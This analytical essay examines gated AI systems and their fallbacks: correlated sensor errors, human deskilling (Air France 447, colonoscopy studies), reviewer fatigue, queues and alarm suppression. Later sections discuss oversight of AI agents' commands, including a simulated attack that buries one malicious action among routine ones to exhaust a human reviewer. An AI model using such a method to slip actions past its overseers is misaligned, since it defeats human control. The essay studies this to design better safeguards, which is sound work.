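On these numbers, the most restrictive arrangement is the worst, with a higher expected loss than a single sensor. Choosing between "either" and "both" is the same trade-off as moving a threshold. With a loss ratio of 99, "either" is better only if more than 1% of cases are dangerous, the same 1% at which the gate should start holding welds. Adding the third sensor helps much more than changing direction does.

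The "either of two" rule is better than "two of three" only if a missed danger is more than about 99,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for a reactor, but it is less plausible for a robotaxi if the harm from a false alarm includes harm to people stuck behind the stopped car. The table also omits the price of the third sensor, which could outweigh the benefit of adding it if errors do little harm.

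### When the sensors share a weakness

These gains depend on the sensors making their mistakes independently. Suppose that no sensor can detect one danger in 1,000, and that each sensor still misses 1% of dangers overall. The "either" arrangement then misses about 0.11% of dangers instead of 0.01%, and "two of three" misses about 0.12% instead of 0.03%. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring the miss rate below 0.1%, and if any one of ten sensors could stop the system, it would stop in nearly 10% of harmless cases.

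AI models are likely to share weaknesses, because developers often train them on similar data and the same cases tend to be hard for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Conventional software has a similar problem. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same program, then ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

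Three copies of one weld network would therefore add almost nothing, and three networks trained on the same radiographs might not add much more. An ultrasonic test would probably help more, because it relies on different physics and can reveal some cracks that do not show on a radiograph. Winther and Fredriksen similarly suggest that a car could avoid collisions using radar or laser sensors and simple rules, separate from the AI that interprets its camera images. In the Cruise collision, a basic comparison of wheel speeds stopped the car after the more sophisticated perception system had failed to. This worked by luck, since nobody had designed the comparison to detect a person, but it was separate from the system that had failed.

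Errors can also be correlated across a fleet. Hundreds of cars with the same software and the same rule for requesting help are likely to stop for the same reason at the same time. Making every car more cautious would increase the number that stop together.

### Needless shutdowns

False alarms can be dangerous even in plants with a well-tested shutdown system. A nuclear reactor continues to produce heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, so its cooling has to keep working. Losing a large power station's output can also disturb the grid that supplies its pumps. For this reason, the US nuclear regulator counts unplanned shutdowns among its indicators of plant safety. Restarting a chemical plant after a shutdown can be more dangerous than running it steadily. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery while workers were restarting a unit.

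Suppose a plant has one needless shutdown a year, and one shutdown in 10,000 leads to a serious accident because something else fails. If a new AI controller raises the number to ten a year, the annual chance of such an accident rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, even though the safety function works every time. The monitor that Winther and Fredriksen recommend for reliability would also make the plant safer, by returning control to the old program before a shutdown becomes necessary. Before a company describes its AI's mistakes as "only a reliability problem", it should estimate how many extra shutdowns they will cause and what can go wrong in each one.

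## Falling back to people working without the AI

People get out of practice when an AI does their work, unlike a plant's old control program, which works as well on the day it takes over as it did ten years earlier. So when the fallback is a person, premise 4, that the fallback does no worse than the AI would have done, can be true when a company installs the AI and false two years later, even if nobody has changed the gate.

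### A threshold for fallible people

The 1% threshold for welds assumed that restricting a dangerous case removes all its danger, much as the weld study assumed a perfect inspector. People miss some of the dangerous cases they receive and do serious harm in some cases that were safe. For instance, an inspector may order a repair to a sound weld, and the repair may leave a crack.

Let f be the share of dangerous cases that people still miss, and g the share of harmless cases in which they introduce a harm as bad as a wrongful permission. Permitting a case has an expected harm of pL, as before. Restricting it now has an expected cost of pfL + (1 − p)(B + gL). The gate should restrict when the first is larger, which means when

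p > (B + gL) / (B + gL + (1 − f)L).

With L = 99B, f = 20% and g = 2%, the threshold is 2.98/82.18, or about 3.6%.

| Dangerous cases people miss (f) | Harmless cases people harm (g) | Restrict when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 2% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 10.7% |

The threshold hardly changes if people miss a fifth of the dangerous cases, but it nearly triples if they harm one in 50 of the harmless ones, because almost all the cases near the threshold are harmless. Out of 100 restricted cases with p at 2%, people would on average catch 1.6 of the two dangerous ones and create about two new dangers among the other 98.

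Raising the disproportion factor D cannot fix this. When people were assumed to make no errors, a D of 10 lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.1%. With f at 20% and g at 2%, it lowers the threshold only from 3.6% to about 2.6%, because D also multiplies the harm that people introduce. However large D becomes, the threshold stays above g/(g + 1 − f), which is about 2.4% here.

A firm has to estimate f and g for the cases its gate restricts. Those may be the dark or ambiguous radiographs, so an inspector's average miss rate over all radiographs is probably lower than the miss rate on those cases.

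### Comparing the AI with the process it replaced

Tan, whose procedure sorts engineering work by the kind of oversight it needs, also worked out when a gated AI does better than the earlier process. The comparison applies to tasks that recur often enough for error rates to mean something. A gate admits some of the AI's outputs, and people handle the rest. Compared with having people do everything as they did before, the share of results that meet the requirement changes by

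gain = P(E)[q − η − γ + ω].

- **P(E)** is the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI's output, which is the coverage.
- **q** is how often the earlier process would have gone wrong on those same admitted cases.
- **η** (eta) is how often an admitted output fails the written specification that the gate is supposed to enforce.
- **γ** (gamma) is how often an admitted output meets the written specification but not the real requirement, because the specification left something out.
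- **ω** (omega) is how often an admitted output fails the written specification but meets the real requirement anyway.

Some admitted outputs are wrong even though they meet the specification, which happens at rate γ. Others are wrong and fail it. Admitted outputs fail the specification at rate η, but this includes outputs that are fine anyway, at rate ω, so the rate of wrong outputs that fail it is η − ω. The AI's true error rate on admitted work is therefore η + γ − ω. The gain is the old error rate minus this new one, multiplied by the share of cases affected.

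ω counts only work that the gate let through, although Tan's name for it, the "over-restriction residual", could suggest that it counts good work the gate turned away.

Suppose the gate admits 60% of cases, people used to get 5% of those wrong, η and γ are 1% each, and ω is zero. The gain is 0.6 × 3%, or 1.8 percentage points.

The value of q should be people's error rate on the cases the gate admits, not their overall error rate. If people err in 5% of all cases but in only 1% of the easy ones, and the gate admits the easy ones, the bracket becomes 1% − 1% − 1% and the AI makes things worse by 0.6 percentage points.

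The formula also leaves out the other 40% of cases. Tan assumes that people do as well on them as they would have if the AI had never been introduced, so these cases don't affect the comparison. If people have become 5 points worse at them, the loss is 0.4 × 5, or 2 points, which is more than the gain of 1.8. A decline of 4.5 points would exactly cancel the gain.

Higher coverage makes the average less sensitive to people losing skill. If the gate admitted 90% of cases on the same terms, the gain would be 2.7 points, and people would have to get 27 points worse on the remaining 10% to cancel it. But they would then practise only on that 10%, which may well be the hardest cases. If the AI went offline for a day, any skill they had lost would affect every case.

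Tan suggests hiding the rejected output from the person who takes over, which would provide evidence, though not proof, that the assumption holds. Tan offers no such comparison for cases where people accept or reject the AI's drafts, partly because those people have already seen the AI's work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people get worse at the work automation leaves to them. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate and with monitoring the machine.

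Skills fade when people don't use them, so an expert operator may become clumsy. Yet operators mostly take over when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Watching is also a poor way to stay ready, because research on vigilance suggests that people cannot pay close attention to a display where little happens for much more than half an hour.

Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand. The next generation would not have that experience. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would get the least practice.

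*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for measuring what people can do once AI help ends, cites a study by Casner and colleagues in which rarely practised flying skills deteriorated in automated cockpits. Mental skills such as navigation and remembering procedures deteriorated most. A pilot may therefore still handle the controls well but be slow to work out what is happening.

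### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the two co-pilots to fly the plane while the captain was on a rest break. This was a conservative failure default, since the automation returned control to people when its speed data became unreliable.

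The readings were wrong for less than a minute. The crew needed to keep the aircraft's angle and engine power steady until the readings recovered. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and all 228 people aboard died.

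France's accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. The cockpit also had no clear display showing that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. The flight director, which shows the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at times directed the pilots to raise the nose. The co-pilots faced this harder task after the flight controls had dropped to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

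In the threshold's terms, this was a harm of type g, because the aircraft was in little danger when the automation disconnected and the people who took over created the danger. The outcome was also rare. The investigators studied more than a dozen similar losses of speed readings, and the other crews had all kept control, so a default can work many times even when its fallback is weak.

The co-pilots had never received the relevant training, so the accident is not clear evidence that automation erodes skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling*, losing an ability one already has, from *never-skilling*, failing to develop it because a machine does the work people normally learn from. The two need different remedies, since someone who never learned a skill needs more than a refresher course.

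### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and patients whose doctors find adenomas more often are less likely to develop it.

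Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The system switched on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

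The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in medicine for an average of almost 28 years. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The design is weak, however, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. They did not assign the periods at random, so something else may have changed between them. The clinics did get busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may hurry, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Two of the clinics had started with unusually high detection rates, which might have fallen anyway. The number of advanced adenomas per patient, the more worrying kind, did not change.

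Even so, the study shows a problem with the usual way of testing AI. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't. A trial confined to those months would show a benefit of about 3 points. Yet the rate across all patients in those months was 24%, compared with 28.4% before the clinics had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the advantage in randomised trials, which averages 8.1 points across 20 trials, may come from worse performance in the comparison group. However, they did not find a statistically significant difference between colonoscopies with AI and those done before it was introduced. The apparent harm to patients as a whole is therefore less certain than the drop in unassisted detection.

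### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling except the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

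| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and only while it was on. (Their rate after AI looks better than before, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctors had performed the colonoscopies.)

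This design is better because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the result rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall of a few points. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres, so it would not show a decline in detection limited to those small growths. The Polish figures on advanced adenomas leave open that possibility.

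Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI entirely, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. They suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI.

That would be good for doctors, but it would not help a gate that lets the AI handle 60% of cases and gives people the rest, because those people would still work alongside the AI every day, as in Poland. If skill recovers only after people stop using the AI, it will not have recovered when the next restricted case arrives. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors who kept using such a system maintained their detection rates without it, although they may have been improving with experience over that time.

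### What ten minutes with a chatbot does

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but they last minutes instead of months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fractions to solve, some of them with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The assistant then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 71% and the others solved 77%. (An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, but it had probably excluded more of the weak participants from one group than from the other.)

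The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves, although all the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

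The experiment is better evidence about a sudden handover than about long-term decline, because a quarter of an hour is too short to lose a skill. Participants were also not paid for correct answers. Liu and colleagues think people gave up sooner because they had come to expect immediate answers, but the difference in skip rates was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

Other studies have found that people learn from AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons who had practised stitching kidney wounds with an AI showing them an expert's movements outperformed a control group with the guidance switched off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and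 included only six doctors.

The effect probably depends on what the AI leaves people to do. A surgeon following a guide still makes every stitch, but someone who copies an answer gets no practice. A gate is more like copying, because people do no work on the cases it lets through.

### How well people do alone

People may still outperform the AI after losing some skill, but they may also do much worse than it with their skills intact. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians. Both worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

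The physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches. Without them, the figure was 22%, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. "Unassisted" can therefore mean with or without these resources, and a hospital that loses internet search along with the AI in a network failure has the weaker fallback.

The physicians were generalists, while hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Still, a rule that always left hard cases to a lone generalist would be hard to defend, because it would replace a system that is right five times in six with a person who is right about one time in three.

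However, a gate restricts only some cases. If the AI were right 83% of the time overall but only 25% of the time when it was unsure, the generalists might do better than the AI on the cases they received. To choose a fallback, a hospital needs to know how accurate the AI and the generalists each are on the restricted cases, which can't be learned from averages over all cases.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, cites prospective research in real care in which adding AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Radpour's argument is about combining people with AI. If a person notices 80% of hazards, an AI notices 70%, and they miss things independently, both miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If a tired person on a night shift notices half, the share both miss rises to 15%.

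Radpour uses these invented numbers to defend imperfect AI, but they also show how a restriction can do harm. Switching the AI off raises the share of missed hazards from 6% to 20%, or from 15% to 50% on the night shift. A restriction could instead remove the AI's authority to decide but keep it as a second reader. This works only if people don't simply copy the AI, and Radpour recognises such copying as the most dangerous case.

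### When advice makes experts worse

Experts sometimes copy the AI's wrong advice, as clinicians did in the knee-scan trial that Bauer cites. A review that Tan cites found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. Explanations may not help either. In another study Tan cites, they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes clinicians who dropped a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice, and warns that they may learn the mistake.

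Expecting help may be enough. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment with mammograms in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) examines what people never think of once they have seen the AI's answer. For example, an AI asked to list the hazards of a robot that cares for elderly people at home might concentrate on collisions and mechanical faults. An engineer reviewing the list would check those entries carefully and perhaps never ask what happens when someone with dementia misunderstands a warning light. People spend most of their time checking the list because, unlike looking for omissions, that task can be finished. Siddique estimates, but has not measured, that roughly 60–70% of the time goes to checking and 30–40% to looking for omissions.

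Better evidence comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites. Consultants with access to the AI performed 19 percentage points worse than those without it on tasks the AI could not do well.

Following an AI's advice equally often in every case can make an expert more accurate on ordinary cases but less accurate on unusual ones. Suppose an expert working alone is right 80% of the time, and with AI advice adopts the AI's answer in 40% of cases, whether or not it is correct. If the AI is right in 95% of ordinary cases, the expert's accuracy on those rises to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80%, or 86%. If the AI is right in only half of the unusual cases, the expert's accuracy on those falls to 68%.

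A well-designed gate sends unusual cases to people. The AI's answer is most likely to mislead in these cases, and showing it to the person who takes over may be worse than showing nothing. The argument for unaided judgement is therefore strongest in the cases where a conservative default calls for it.

People can keep some of the benefits of both AI help and unaided work. In one arrangement Siddique recommends, the engineer analyses the system first and then asks the AI what is missing. In another, people and the AI work separately and a lead analyst combines their findings. Both take more of people's time than reviewing an AI draft, which will make them unpopular with managers who bought the AI to save time, but they also keep people in practice.

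### What a working fallback needs

An organisation can easily name a person as the fallback in its procedure without checking whether that person could cope. Whether the fallback would work depends on practice, time, staffing, information and measurement.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impossible. This may not be enough, since doctors at the Polish clinics performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in about three months and apparently still got worse. Practice probably works better when people find out what they missed, and a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. A weld inspector could practice on old radiographs with known flaws and check the answers afterwards. Practice should also cover the rare situations when people would have to take over, since plenty of ordinary flying experience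 wasn't enough for the Air France co-pilots.

A person can serve as a fallback only if they can understand the situation in the time available. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who needs 15 minutes to catch up can't take over in time if an aircraft has four minutes left. When a person can't catch up in time, the designer has to find a safe state that lasts until they can, or keep them involved throughout.

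Organisations can easily overlook how much extra work an outage creates for their staff. If the AI handles 60% of cases and the firm keeps only enough people for the other 40%, an outage gives each of them 2.5 times the usual work. If the AI handles 90%, each person has ten times the usual work. A construction yard can postpone welding during an outage, but an emergency department can't postpone care, so it needs either spare staff or a plan for which patients to treat first.

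People need to know when the AI has handed over to them, why, and what it had already done. The Air France crew would have learned more from the message "speed readings disagree" than from a series of alarms about the consequences. For a restricted weld, telling the inspector "image too dark" is useful and probably won't bias their judgement. Telling them "probably no crack" encourages them to agree, so that message can wait until they have recorded a view.

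Trattner separates *tool-removal cost*, the gap between how well people do today with the AI and without it, from the effect of past AI use on what they can later do alone. Suppose inspectors found 80% of cracks before they had an AI. If they now find 90% with it and 80% without it, the tool-removal cost is 10 points, but they are as good at working alone as they were before. If they find 80% with it and 70% without it, the gap is still 10 points, but they have become worse at working alone. Telling these cases apart requires a record from before the AI arrived or a comparable group that doesn't use it.

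Results with the AI switched on don't reliably show how well people will work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found that people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they then did alone.

An organisation with no data can start from established methods for estimating human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two, THERP and CREAM, which estimate the chance of a mistake from the task and the working conditions. Larouzee and colleagues took their 2% starting figure for misread radiographs from a method of this kind. Xiao and colleagues warn that good data are scarce. A generic figure also cannot show that a particular team has got worse since last year.

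Finding that out takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a clinic would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before the AI and 800 after. A single doctor who does ten a week would need more than three years in total, by which time any decline would already have affected patients. Pooling results across doctors is quicker but can hide a doctor who has got much worse. Weld inspectors are quicker to test because a firm can slip radiographs with known cracks into their normal work and learn their miss rate within weeks.

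A firm has to take the first set of measurements before anyone switches the AI on. If it doesn't, it can still find out how good its people are now, but it won't know q, the old error rate in Tan's formula, so it can't tell how much worse they have become.

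## When cautious referrals overload the reviewers

The number of cracks an inspector misses also depends on how many radiographs arrive that day, which the gate controls. A lower threshold sends more cases to people, and when danger is rare, nearly all the extra cases are harmless. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong spend less time on each case and start to expect the next one to be fine. They then approve some dangerous cases that the gate correctly stopped. If a manager responds to a resulting accident by lowering the threshold again, reviewers get even more cases.

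Premise 5, that restriction does not wear out the safeguard, can fail when cautious referrals overload the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly goes wrong. If a reviewer approves everything, the records don't show whether the reviewer found no problems or stopped reading.

### When more referrals catch fewer dangerous cases

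Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the dangerous cases at 20 referrals a day, but only 60% at 200. Over an eight-hour day, the time available for each case falls from 24 minutes to 2.4, so even a diligent reviewer could miss more. Suppose also that a gate ranks 1,000 cases a day by risk, and ten of them are dangerous. The table compares a gate that ranks them well with one that ranks them badly.

| Gate | Dangerous cases in the top 20 | Dangerous cases in the top 200 | Caught with 20 referrals | Caught with 200 referrals |
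|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well | 7 | 9 | 6.65 | 5.4 |
| Ranks badly | 4 | 9 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Referring 200 cases catches fewer dangerous ones than referring 20 if the top 20 contain more than 0.60/0.95, or 63%, of the dangerous cases in the top 200. Extra referrals are more likely to do harm when the gate ranks cases well, because most of the dangerous cases are already in the top 20.

The same figures can be used to estimate how likely a case must be to be dangerous before referring it increases total catches. If the catch rate falls in a straight line between 20 and 200 referrals, each extra referral lowers it by 35/180, or about 0.19 percentage points. With seven dangerous cases already among the referrals, one more referral lowers the expected number of catches among them by 7 × 0.00194, or about 0.0136. The new case adds about 0.95p expected catches, where p is the chance that it is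 dangerous, so the total rises only if p is above about 1.4%.

A weld with a 1.2% chance of being cracked is above the basic 1% threshold, so it is worth inspecting if the inspector has time to spare, but not if it takes attention away from welds that are more likely to be cracked. Raising the disproportion factor D doesn't change this, because when inspectors have no time to spare, referring a weld with less than a 1.4% chance of being cracked adds more danger than it removes.

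### Queues

If the reviewer doesn't rush, cases wait instead. Suppose 30 referrals arrive each hour and the reviewer clears 25. The backlog grows by five cases an hour, reaching 40 by the end of an eight-hour day and 200 after five such days. By then a new case waits a full working day, and the wait keeps growing as long as referrals arrive faster than the reviewer clears them. Waymo's remote workers fell behind in this way during the San Francisco blackout.

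Delays become long even before that point, because cases arrive unevenly. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and varying handling times, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ the number the reviewer can clear. With μ at 25, the average is 12 minutes for 20 arrivals an hour, one hour for 24, and ten hours for 24.9. A manager who hires just enough reviewers for the average number of referrals will therefore get a queue that never settles.

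The designer also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. If the system approves it automatically, overload turns a conservative default into a permissive one. If the system keeps holding it, the hold has to remain safe for as long as the case waits.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, looks for the best threshold for AI agents that run commands on a computer. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run and refers the rest to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand and set a cost for each decision:

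| Label | Cost of letting it run | Cost of referring it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (42 actions) | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval (52) | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked (31) | 50 | 1 |

At these prices, letting all 125 actions run costs 1,810 and referring them all costs 73. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest, but the scores did not separate safe actions from dangerous ones well enough to improve much on referring everything. If reviewers never erred, the guard should refer every action.

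Turan then simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of C cases, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per case to a minimum of 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of referrals so far. With C at 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th referral and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
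|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, referring everything is worse than referring about two thirds. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about people. The risk scores are real measurements, though Turan compares them with one person's labels. Three simulated reviewers, also language models, agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions.

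We can also infer little about ordinary use from the best share of 64% to 72%. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, because the test set was deliberately weighted toward hard cases. A gate should refer a far smaller share when one case in 1,000 is dangerous.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In another of Turan's simulations, this attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 routine actions when the guard refers 88% of them. When the guard refers only 26%, the attack never succeeds with fewer than about 100 routine actions. Raising the referral threshold protects against this attack only if the guard still refers the malicious action, and it might not refer a well-disguised one.

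### How real reviewers behave

Real people did much worse than Turan's simulated reviewer in one large test, and tiredness explains only part of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using its programming agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

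Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing permission requests with that classifier, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. Fatigue may account for the fall from 17% to 5%, but 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They had probably come to expect every request to be routine, as nearly all are. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests.

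In breast cancer screening, by contrast, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no drop in the share of cancers that specialists caught over 200 consecutive cases. The study followed 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, recalling 4.7% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th case. However, an earlier Norwegian study found a small decline in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

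So 200 cases in a row did little harm among the specialists, while the programmers approved nearly everything after 50. The specialists chose their own pace and breaks, and reading images was their job, whereas a permission request interrupts a programmer's work. A weld inspector is closer to the specialists, unless a daily quota forces the inspector to hurry.

Alerts in hospitals and clinics are more like the programmer's requests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their acceptance of new reminders did not steadily decline over the following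 months. This suggests that useless alerts reduce acceptance more than a heavy workload does.

More recent reviews describe the same pressure. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took about 71 hours of staff time, or less than five seconds per alert. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a study in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of drug-allergy alerts, often because the reaction was mild or the allergy was only a probable match.

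However, a high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may be a sound decision when the alert is a duplicate or a known exception. If 95% of alerts are false, a perfect clinician overrides 95% of them. To learn whether clinicians have stopped paying attention, a hospital has to check how many of the alerts they dismissed were correct.

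### Alarms that people switched off

People may also respond to false alarms by disabling the alarm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff disabled alarms because earlier ones had exhausted the nurses. Programmers do the same. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its agent began with permission checks switched off.

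An older example is the crash of Korean Air flight 801 on 6 August 1997. The aircraft flew into the ground short of Guam's airport at night, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard, according to *Boeing 747-300* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Air traffic controllers had a system that should have warned them when an aircraft was too low. Investigators concluded that the warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, early enough for controllers to alert the crew (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022).

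The warning didn't sound because the FAA had restricted it to get rid of nuisance alarms. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a document from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains that new settings had confined the warning to a ring one nautical mile wide, starting 54 miles out. Staff had reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure, but it was still in place two and a half years after taking effect. The crew's mistakes were the main cause of the accident. A separate cockpit alarm worked, and the first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing, but the captain did not respond properly.

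After the crash, the FAA adjusted the controllers' warning system and switched it back on. It still gave about 18 nuisance alarms a day, so controllers had some reason to doubt any given alarm.

Uber's engineers also weakened a safeguard to limit false alarms. In March 2018 one of the company's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had worried that the software would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist, so it had made the software wait one second before emergency braking. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over.

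The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour, then waited one second before responding. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that could no longer prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was still travelling at about 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

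The car could not have stopped in time at the software's braking limit, even without the one-second delay. It needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 23 left when the delay began. Braking at once would still have reduced the impact speed. The NTSB accepted that such a delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that it reduced safety when combined with the decision not to brake hard.

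Uber was relying on the operator to intervene during that second. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

A designer who compares thresholds on paper may therefore choose one so strict that people bypass the gate because of its false alarms. A looser gate that they leave on can stop more danger.

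### Protecting reviewers' attention

A *referral budget* limits how many cases each reviewer receives, ideally to the number at which measured performance starts to fall. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to stay within such limits. For each image, it chooses between the AI and a person based on the image and how many cases the person has already handled. It was more accurate than methods that assume people perform equally well all day, but the people were simulated. The researchers cite one real example, a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical.

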